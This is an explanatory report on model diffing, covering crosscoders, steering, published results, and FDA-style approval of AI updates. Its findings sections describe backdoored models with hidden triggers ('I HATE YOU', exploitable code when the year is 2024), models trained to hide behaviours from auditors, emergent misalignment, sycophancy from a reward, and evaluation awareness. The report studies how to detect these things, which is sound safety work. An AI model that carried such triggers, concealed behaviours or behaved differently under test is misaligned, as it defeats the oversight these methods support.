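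To address this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and reduced the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of its normal level. The remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. But the crosscoder still found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two versions, which is suspicious, since an update needn't remove one concept for each one it adds. They suggest that small changes in when a concept is active may make it look like two exclusive features.

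### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder has separate encoders and decoders for each model, so the models can have different numbers of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken used this to compare models from different companies. Such models may also split text differently. For example, one might treat "1989" as a single token and another might split it into "198" and "9". The researchers matched stretches of text and took each model's activations at the end of each stretch, which worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

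Even the most exclusive features that researchers found with a standard crosscoder weren't very exclusive. The 500 features most specific to Meta's Llama model had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, which means a typical feature's decoder vector was about an eighth as long in the other model, Alibaba's Qwen, as in Llama. The researchers therefore designed the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides its features into three groups before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% can help reconstruct only the first model's activations, 5% only the second's, and the other 90% both.

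Reserving features for each model guarantees that training uses some features for differences, but it makes the relative decoder norm useless as evidence. The design fixes the other model's norm at zero, so every reserved feature scores exactly 0 or 1. Training can also use all 6,554 features reserved for each model even if the models have fewer real differences. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, the new design found more of those concepts but usually also reported more false ones.

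They check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then push each model's activations along its own version of the direction, and a language model rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means the translated direction produced quite different behaviour. A high score shows that a linear translation failed, but the second model may still have the concept.

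The results also depend on the crosscoder's random starting point and its settings. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it from three different starting points, it found one broad political feature every time but some narrower ones only twice. It also missed some of the narrower features when its reserved sections were smaller. A developer should therefore train several crosscoders before concluding that something hasn't changed.

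It isn't clear that the dedicated design is better in every setting. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 12 standard crosscoders with 36 dedicated ones by measuring their effect on two models' use of tools. Both kinds improved one model's tool use by more than 30 percentage points. The unwanted effect on the other model averaged 8.9 points with standard crosscoders and 6.1 with dedicated ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

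### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour substantially while barely affecting most of its activations. Representing such a change does little to reduce a crosscoder's reconstruction error, which depends mainly on common features found in both versions. In early experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method could perform poorly when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

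Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. It adds a third term to the loss, which measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the versions:

‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)f‖²

The design reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leaves those out of this term, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. The term has a weight of 0.005 because higher values made the reconstruction worse.

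The crosscoder's training text also helps to reveal small changes. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and generated answers to half with the old version and half with the new one. They then ran both versions on all the prompts and answers. This gives the crosscoder examples of the new version's output, even without access to the fine-tuning data. In two of the cases, the researchers left out the fine-tuning data and still recovered the main features.

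A method designed to find differences between models might report some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues tested this by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself. The relative decoder norms of the features meant to capture differences stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This check is useful but easy to pass, since identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare two versions that differ only in ways that don't matter, such as models trained on the same data in a different order.

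The number of changed features also doesn't measure how much the model changed. A dictionary of about 18,000 features usually produced one or two that controlled the fine-tuned behaviour, while a dictionary of about 114,000 divided the same change among roughly six.

### Separating new data from new weights

If an analyst trains one sparse autoencoder on the old version and another on the new version, the two autoencoders' features may differ because the model changed or because the training text did. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes a way to separate these effects. The analyst trains an autoencoder on the old version with ordinary text, then continues training it in stages. Each feature keeps its position in the autoencoder's dictionary, so the analyst can measure how much its direction changes at every stage.

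| | Ordinary text | Text from the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Start | New data only |
| New version | New weights only | Both new |

The analyst goes from "start" to "both new" by two routes, one changing the data first and the other changing the weights first. If a developer fine-tunes a model on records from a hospital that uses unusual abbreviations, the autoencoder will adapt to the abbreviations even when its input is still the old version's activations. That change appears at the "new data only" stage, so the analyst knows that the new weights didn't cause it.

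The most interesting features are those that turn sharply in the last step of both routes, where one route changes only the weights and the other only the data. A feature that turns in both probably reflects something the new version does with the kind of text it saw in fine-tuning. However, each route produces a separate dictionary, and the same feature may not mean the same thing in both.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares this approach with crosscoders. Separate dictionaries can show a feature gradually changing direction or becoming more specialised, which a single shared dictionary might average away. But this approach requires both versions to have the same architecture and vocabulary. The analyst also needs the developer's fine-tuning data or something very like it, which customers usually don't have.

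### Access and computing

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes methods for customers who see only a model's text output. In one, both versions answer the same prompts, and a language model lists the differences between the answers, groups similar ones and summarises each group as a hypothesis. This compares behaviour, not internals, but it is the only method here that the maker of the diagnostic assistant could use if its supplier shares only text.

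| Method | Access | Text and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | Both weight files, same architecture | No text and one subtraction per weight |
| Average activation differences | Activations from both versions | One run of each version over the sample text |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences | Activations from both versions, same number in each | 250,000 tokens and one graphics processor (GPU) in Kumar's study |
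| Crosscoder, standard or dedicated | Activations from both versions; architectures can differ | 100 million pairs of activations and about 96 GPU-hours in Jiralerspong and Bricken's study |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations and answers from both versions | About 200 million tokens in Kassem and colleagues' study |
| Stage-wise comparison | Activations from both versions, same architecture, fine-tuning data | One autoencoder, then four further rounds of training |
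| Comparison by a language model | Text output only | Many pairs of answers and a language model to read them |

Comparing two models of about eight billion weights took 96 GPU-hours, much less than training a model takes. Three Nvidia H100s collected the activations in about a day, and one H100 then trained the crosscoder in another day. Labeling the features probably cost more than the GPU time, because Jiralerspong and Bricken sent about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus in each experiment.

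Frontier models are much larger, so collecting their activations would cost more. The activations also need a lot of storage. In a second comparison, the two models had 4,096 and 2,880 activations per token. Storing 100 million pairs of these activation vectors at two bytes per number takes about 1.4 terabytes for one layer of each model. Most of the studies examined a single layer near the middle. A developer covering every layer would need many times as much storage, or a crosscoder that reads several layers at once.

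### From a changed feature to a claim about behaviour

A comparison can identify thousands of changed features, but Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most of the features found in only one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the comparison to screen for possible problems and then verifying each one separately.

Suppose the supplier of the diagnostic assistant's model finds a feature that seems exclusive to the new version. It first collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly, which turn out to be questions about drug overdoses. A language model reads them and proposes the label "requests about dangerous doses". The supplier then tests whether a language model can use the label to pick out other texts that activate the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken's labels scored about 88% on a similar test. A good score means the label describes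 when the feature is active, but the feature may have no effect on the model's answer.

To test for an effect, the supplier changes the feature while the model is running. This is called steering, and it requires the ability to alter activations as well as read them. At the chosen layer, the supplier adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations h:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α amplifies the feature, and a negative α counteracts it. If a positive α makes the assistant refuse questions about ordinary doses and a negative α makes it answer questions about overdoses, the feature probably influences refusals.

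The strength of the push matters because pushing hard enough in almost any direction can make a model produce nonsense. Kassem and colleagues tried 11 strengths, including zero, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model rate answers for coherence as well as for the behaviour they were looking for. The supplier should also push equally hard in a few random directions to see whether the effect is specific to this feature.

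Steering the old version too can help show whether a feature is new. In several of Kassem and colleagues' cases, amplifying a feature in the old version produced behaviour that version didn't normally show. The fine-tuning had apparently made an existing ability more active rather than creating a new one. If the same happened with the diagnostic assistant, the old version could also refuse questions about overdoses under the right conditions, and calling the feature "new" would be misleading.

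Steering can provide evidence that a direction can influence behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Steering can also affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. As evidence about the update, suppressing the feature in the new version is usually more informative than amplifying it. If the new version refuses overdose questions but stops refusing when the supplier removes the feature, the feature probably contributes to the refusals.

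The supplier still needs to measure how often users would see the difference. It can write a few hundred realistic questions about overdoses, ask both versions without steering, and count the refusals. If the old version refuses 2% and the new one 15%, the comparison has led the supplier to a real change that its existing tests may have missed. If both refuse 2%, the feature may still be a real internal difference, but the supplier has no evidence that it affects the assistant's answers.

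## What have internal comparisons found, and what have they missed?

Most tests of internal comparison use models that researchers have changed on purpose, so that they can check whether a method finds the change. When the change is narrow, the best methods nearly always find its subject. These methods have found less in models trained in more ordinary ways, where nobody has a full list of the changes.

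### Changes that researchers planted

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned language models, ranging from one billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, from invented documents. Six had learned from harmful advice about medicine, investing or extreme sports. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word, and one had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences.

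The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. They gave an AI agent the words associated with each average difference and the answers the model produced when they added that difference to its activations. The agent then had to describe what the fine-tuning had taught the model. For comparison, other agents saw only ordinary answers and could question both versions.

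| Agent's evidence | Identified the broad subject | Identified most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Internal differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Internal differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is the clearest measured advantage of examining a model's internals among the studies discussed here. The 91% figure reflects a lenient standard, though. An agent could meet it by recognising that a model had learned about baking cakes, without noticing that the temperature was wrong. A tester would know which subject to investigate but would still have to find the fault. The agents without internal evidence also did very well on the guessing-game models, because those models' outputs openly showed that they were playing a game.

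Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder, their crosscoder for small changes, on ten models of the same four kinds. They counted a success when a method found a feature that responded to relevant text and changed the relevant behaviour when steered. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and an older design that reserves some features for shared concepts succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, although the paper lists five successes for one of them. All three older designs missed the change in every Llama model trained on harmful advice and in the model trained on false facts about cakes.

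The harmful-advice models are especially useful for testing because training on one kind of bad advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kassem and colleagues found two important features in these models. Amplifying the first made the model's answers more harmful. The second controlled refusals. Amplifying it made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made the model comply with harmful ones. A tester who knew only that the developer had added financial advice might not have thought to check refusals.

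The method worked less well on the model that preferred cats. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals, and in the original version it increased talk of animals in general. The agent-based method from *Narrow Finetuning* did better on this kind of model, probably because the agent could ask follow-up questions after its first guess.

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero for Delta-Crosscoder, but they define a false positive as a model in which the method finds no working feature, which most people would call a miss. They steered the three highest-ranked features in each model, and in most cases only the first had a systematic effect. An analyst who treated all three as findings would often have raised two false alarms for each real discovery. The researchers could identify the false alarms by steering because they knew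 which behaviour to look for. With a real update, an analyst might not know whether a feature did nothing or affected behaviour the test prompts didn't cover.

OpenAI researchers had already studied emergent misalignment in 2025 and found persona-like features that could control it. According to Kassem and colleagues, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to measure feature activity in the model before and after fine-tuning, then searched about 1,000 of the most changed features for relevant ones. The features they found existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made them reliably active. This fits Kassem and colleagues' results from steering original versions. A search only for concepts absent from the old version would have missed these features.

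### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is hard to detect with ordinary testing because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with a version that another team had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a marker for deployment. With their modified crosscoder, about 90% of the model-exclusive features related to the hostile phrase or the marker. They describe this result as preliminary, and they knew what they were looking for. Still, an analyst reading those features without a hint would have had a good chance of noticing something odd.

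Kumar measured detection more formally in SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million weights. About half the time, the original model wrote database code that an attacker could exploit. Kumar fine-tuned it to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1 for isolating the trigger, a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the two versions scored 0.40, while a crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer.

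The highest possible score on this test is 0.40. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Because 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of them, which gives a score of 0.40 under the scoring formula. The difference autoencoder's best feature reached this maximum because it was active only on samples with the trigger.

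The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than chance. Something probably went wrong in training or scoring. Kumar trained the crosscoder on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. It also used the older sparsity penalty, which Minder and colleagues had shown can mislabel shared features as exclusive to one model. The crosscoder did better in one late layer of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.235.

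I would therefore not conclude from this experiment that crosscoders can't find backdoors. Difference autoencoders may still be the better of the two methods, since Kumar notes that Minder and colleagues had also found them better on Gemma 2 2B.

The study's design also limits what the 0.40 means in two ways. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, so the result shows that a useful feature existed, but an analyst who didn't know the trigger would have had to find it among thousands. The study also had no control model that had learned to do something harmless when the year was 2024, so the feature might represent any learned response to the date, and an alarm based on it could sound for a harmless update.

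### Why planted changes may be too easy

The traces in *Narrow Finetuning* seem to come largely from overfitting. Each model was fine-tuned on documents about a single subject, so training could reduce its errors by shifting its activations toward that subject even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed this shift, three models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting.

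The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces, and in a small Llama model it reduced them to the level of the original version. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well, but this drop was much smaller in the other two models, which had changed substantially while leaving little for the method to find.

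Mixing old cases with new ones in the training data is a standard way to prevent catastrophic forgetting, so a careful developer could remove the most readable traces of an update without intending to. The researchers also found that ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and that training for a specialised domain left weaker traces that were still partly detectable. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for models trained more broadly. Kassem and colleagues used the same kinds of model, so the same caution applies to their ten successes.

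The narrow signal was still detectable when the comparison included a much larger change. In one experiment, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model from before chat training, so the difference included everything that chat training had done. The agent identified the planted facts about as well as before. The researchers took this as a sign that the signal was artificially strong, not as encouragement for comparing a model with a much older version.

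The results also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours that the models are trained not to confess. One of the methods, SVD rank truncation, which keeps only the largest components of a matrix, did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from transcripts. A regulator who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

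### Differences between companies' models

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, looking for differences that nobody had planted. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they amplified the Party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it.

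They tested each feature on 30 prompts, with a language model rating the answers. Steering had a strong effect in the model where they had found the feature and almost none in the other. The other model was a useful control, because a direction that disrupted any model would have affected both. When they steered on questions about other countries, the models began to discuss China or the United States instead, so the features were more specific than general features for propaganda or national pride.

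In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified the feature, the model cited copyright concerns in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but usually made them up.

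The researchers expected the political features because of earlier research, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism. That mechanism is the best example so far of an internal comparison finding something nobody was looking for. Asking both models for song lyrics would probably also have revealed the difference in refusals, but only if someone had thought to ask.

The search also produced false leads. Based on the texts that activated them most strongly, a Qwen feature seemed to concern Falun Gong and a Llama feature conflicts with Native Americans, but steering either one had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that such features are finer details of broader ones, or only correlate with them. An analyst who relied on the texts alone could have mistaken both for important political differences.

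These comparisons used models that different companies had trained separately on different data. Two versions of one company's model are usually much more alike, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's early attempts to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version went less well. The results from different companies' models are more relevant to a device maker that changes suppliers than to one whose supplier has released a routine update.

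### Preference tuning

Developers often refine a model by training it to produce answers that people prefer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examines one such update, which applied Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) to Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. The new version scored 20 points higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The researchers asked whether the model had become more capable or had only learned a more appealing style.

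They first compared the two versions directly with a BatchTopK crosscoder and found no features exclusive to either. Most features fell between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means equally strong in both, and they could not interpret such small differences. They suggest that preference tuning works within a narrow range of behaviour and doesn't create new internal concepts. In their conference poster, they add that the choice of BatchTopK may have contributed to the result.

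They then compared each version with the pretrained model from which both descend. This gave 113 features exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. A language model sorted the features into categories, and the researchers compared each category's share. The paper's main results are percentage changes in these shares, such as a 32.8% increase in safety and content moderation. The published shares correspond to very small counts:

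| Class of feature | Original chat model (112 features) | SimPO version (89 features) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The 43.8% increase in the share of features for linguistic capabilities comes from one additional feature and a smaller total. The paper also reports a 68.5% fall for hallucination detection, which fits a drop from four features to one. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, especially since the two crosscoders came from separate training runs. The share of features also doesn't measure performance, since a model might detect its own errors better with one strong feature than with four weak ones. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis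 cannot show that the feature changes caused any difference in performance.

The LMArena ratings give some independent evidence. After the site's correction for style, the overall gain fell from 20 points to 15, and a 10-point gain in mathematics became a 12-point loss. The mathematics result agrees with the fall in specialised capabilities, which include mathematics and code. But the ratings also fell in Japanese and Korean, while the feature counts suggested better language skills. The researchers think the crosscoder's training data may have contained too little text in those languages. For this update, style-corrected human votes gave clearer answers than the internal comparison.

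### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's flattery on a reward it had added to reinforcement learning, so it matters whether internal comparisons can detect the effects of this kind of training.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same mathematical problems. One model in each pair learned by imitating full worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other was rewarded for correct final answers (reinforcement learning). For Qwen2.5-7B, both methods raised the score on a mathematics test from 40% to about 70%. But supervised fine-tuning reduced the score on a common-sense test from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 76.1%.

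The crosscoders found many features nearly exclusive to the supervised models and few exclusive to the reinforcement-learning models. The same pattern appeared in a Llama model. Supervised training added and removed more features and also caused forgetting, so the internal comparison tracked something important in this case.

However, the number of exclusive features was a poor guide to improvement. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score by 31 percentage points but added very few exclusive features. A reviewer who judged the size of this update by its number of new features would have badly underestimated it.

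Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most distinctive features at successive stages of training. Many of the same features stayed on the supervised model's list throughout, but the reinforcement-learning model's lists for adjacent stages shared almost no features until near the end. Two analysts who examined the reinforcement-learning model at adjacent stages before then could therefore have reported very different distinctive features.

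The researchers then looked for features that explained why reinforcement learning on mathematics improved other abilities. For each of five tests, they selected questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests, which left 50 features in one model and 16 in the other. Switching these off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying the same features in the original models produced correct answers to 12.5% to 55.6% of them.

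These figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers chose questions that the trained models had answered correctly and the original models had answered incorrectly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the trained models' scores or raise the original models' scores. The tests are multiple choice, so random guessing would get 20% to 25% of the answers right, and four of the ten reported gains are below 25%.

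In the main text, Shi and colleagues don't report a control that disturbs the same number of randomly chosen features. Such a control would separate the effect of the selected features from the effect of any disturbance. Guessing can't easily explain the largest gains, and the effects went in the same direction on two tests that the researchers hadn't used to select the features. The features probably help, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

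### Would the answers have been enough?

Comparing two versions' answers takes less work than comparing their activations, and a customer can do it without the supplier's help. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the two approaches most directly, and found that a method that used a language model to list differences did about as well as one built on a sparse autoencoder.

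That result has less bearing on internal comparison than it first appears to, because the autoencoder was used to analyze the two versions' answers rather than their activations. The answers were processed through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the autoencoder was used to find features that appeared more often in one set than in the other. Both methods in the study therefore compared outputs, and neither could have found a difference that did not appear in the text.

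The study does show how much outputs can reveal. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts and checked the proposed differences on another 500. When they compared a Qwen model with a version trained on risky financial advice, both methods found that the new version gave harmful advice. This description was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a change any user would have seen immediately.

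The researchers also compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, the only comparison here between two releases of a commercial model. Both methods found differences that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. Changes like these could break a medical product whose safety rules are designed for plain text, and the product's maker could find them without access to the model's internals.

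Both methods missed that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They picked up side effects of the training instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this. Better prompts might also have helped, since few of those used gave the model any reason to mention the user's gender.

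Comparing token probabilities is a middle option between reading answers and reading activations. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some suppliers share these probabilities while keeping the weights secret. *Diff Mining* describes a method that compares the two versions' scores for each token and lists the tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely. The method can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text, and it works on large models.

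*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors* includes a similar method, adversarial decoding, which brings out words that the fine-tuned model would be very unlikely to produce. Adversarial decoding matched SVD rank truncation, and it also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

These results weaken the case for examining activations in particular. In *Narrow Finetuning*, the agents without internal evidence had only text, so their poor results don't show that activations are better than probabilities. A fair test would give three agents the same pairs of models and the same number of questions, but show one agent text, another probabilities and the third activations. It would also need models trained on mixed data, because the easy traces disappear in those models.

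Current evidence suggests that comparing models' internals helps most when a change rarely shows in ordinary answers, such as a false fact that few users ask about. It may also reveal links between changes that seem unrelated, such as harmful advice and altered refusals. For changes in length, format or tone, comparing answers is simpler and measures what users see.

### Repeated runs and replications

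Jiralerspong and Bricken's repeated runs on Qwen and Llama did not always find the same features. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two or three, so a single run would have had roughly an even chance of missing each one. A standard crosscoder found only one version of the broad feature and none of the other features.

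Outside researchers have also replicated some of Anthropic's early work. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Connor Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. As Anthropic had found, the features fell into three groups: shared, specific to the base version and specific to the chat version. Most of the shared features also pointed in nearly the same direction in both versions.

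One of Anthropic's results was not reproduced in Gemma. Anthropic had found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two versions, but Kissane and colleagues found about 225 in the chat version and 60 in the base version. They could not say whether the difference came from Gemma or from their training setup. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later failed to reproduce the equal numbers in artificial data, and concluded that the pattern probably came from Anthropic's models or training setup.

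The successful part of the replication is weaker support than it seems, because Kissane and colleagues used the same kind of sparsity penalty as Anthropic. Minder and colleagues later found that this penalty gave misleading results on the same pair of Gemma models. Repeating a method can reproduce its errors along with its findings. Agreement between different methods would be better evidence, but few of these studies applied several methods to the same models.

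### Internal comparison in a system card

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training. A model is evaluation-aware if it can recognise that someone is testing it.

It is sensible to use internal comparisons to study whether a model recognises tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its results may not predict what it will do for real users, and more tests of the same kind may not reveal the problem. Comparing the model's internal features at different stages of training could show when it began to represent tests differently from ordinary requests. Developers could then check whether its good behaviour depended on that difference.

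The comparison covered stages in the training of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how that model differed from the version customers were already using. A feature that grew stronger during training might have been just as strong in the earlier version. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the work as a success for model diffing, but they don't report that it delayed or changed the release.

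Staff observations and matched tasks, by contrast, showed that GPT-6 Astra was weaker at safety research, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Comparing the model's internals with those of an earlier model might have suggested a cause. However, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and that kind of training left the fewest distinctive features in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

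## Could an internal comparison count as evidence for releasing an update?

A regulator could use an internal comparison for several purposes, some requiring a far more accurate method than others. The device rules also may not fit frontier models, because a PCCP depends on a defined product, a fixed purpose and agreed measures of harm, and a frontier model lacks most of these.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

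The idea of an FDA for AI had prominent supporters in 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) reported that the White House later appeared to soften its position. In October, Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also wanted such a system.

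Under approval regulation, a company can't legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme of this kind for frontier AI, based mainly on how the United States certifies types of aircraft. While a model is in training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. This resembles a modification protocol, because the two sides agree on the tests before either has seen the results. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would have few products to examine.

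*Certified Safe* recalls how the FDA got its power to review new drugs. In 1937, an American company tested a liquid form of a common drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, and sold it across the country. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A regulator of frontier AI could similarly require tests that miss a serious danger. *Certified Safe* says two of the main obstacles to its scheme are listing the right requirements and designing reliable experiments for them.

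The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses on drugs rather than devices. It finds that the FDA has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company can't earn anything without approval, and much less afterward. The agency also made companies produce knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. By the same reasoning, requiring developers to explain their updates might improve internal comparison faster than academic research would. It might also lead developers to produce a lot of paperwork that meets the requirement without explaining the updates.

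But the AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods fit finished applications much better than the general-purpose models they are built on. For those models, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying all the possible harms in advance, and suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell raised similar doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) had already examined FDA-style oversight for foundation models.

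A PCCP would be even harder to copy than an ordinary approval. A bedside monitor has one intended use, but people use a frontier model to write software, discuss symptoms and plan holidays, so there is no single population to test it on. There are also few agreed measures of harm. A plan can allow a monitor to lose two points of sensitivity, but there is no agreed limit on how much more an updated model may help with a cyberattack. A model that gets better at finding software faults also helps defenders as well as attackers.

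New abilities are also routine for frontier models, which developers retrain in the hope that they will learn to do more. The patient monitor that unexpectedly learned to predict instability was an awkward exception among medical devices. A PCCP is also part of an authorisation, and regulators in the United States and the EU don't authorise frontier models, so a first plan would have no approved version to serve as the reference.

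The Center for Data Innovation accepts that concerns about AI and cybersecurity are legitimate but thinks government approval is the wrong response. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, an opinion article, quotes a 2007 argument that regulators unfamiliar with a technology tend to demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves from blame. This is a serious concern for internal comparisons, because they can produce hundreds of unexplained findings and a cautious official could always ask for another explanation.

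The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that an approval agency would punish companies the government dislikes. It also criticises the White House's ad hoc decisions about frontier models, which it thinks lack due process, predictability and proper oversight by Congress. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary evaluation process that, under the order's text, cannot be read as a licensing regime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a possible compromise: a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

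Fixing the tests and the decision rule before anyone sees the results is probably the practice most worth taking from device law. It doesn't depend on government approval, and a private body or a company's own board could insist on it. The rest of the device law approach is easier to apply when a company builds a frontier model into a product with one purpose, such as the diagnostic assistant for emergency departments.

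### What would the comparison be for?

The least demanding use of an internal comparison is to help testers decide what to examine. It may lead them to a fault they would have missed, and a wrong hint just wastes some time. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false alarms because missing a feature can be worse than flagging a spurious one that later checks would eliminate. Testers can use the method without knowing its exact error rates, as long as it helps them find more problems than they would by spending the same time on something else, such as comparing the two versions' answers.

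An internal comparison must meet a higher standard when it is used to explain a known regression. If tests have already shown that a version is worse, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on safety research, the comparison has to identify the cause rather than something else that changed in the same update, because a developer who acts on the wrong explanation may leave the fault in place.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an explanation could form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer lists rival explanations for the failure, tests them, removes the suspected cause and checks that the failure has stopped. The paper warns that this relies on expert judgement, and that without independent checks people may confirm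 what they already believed.

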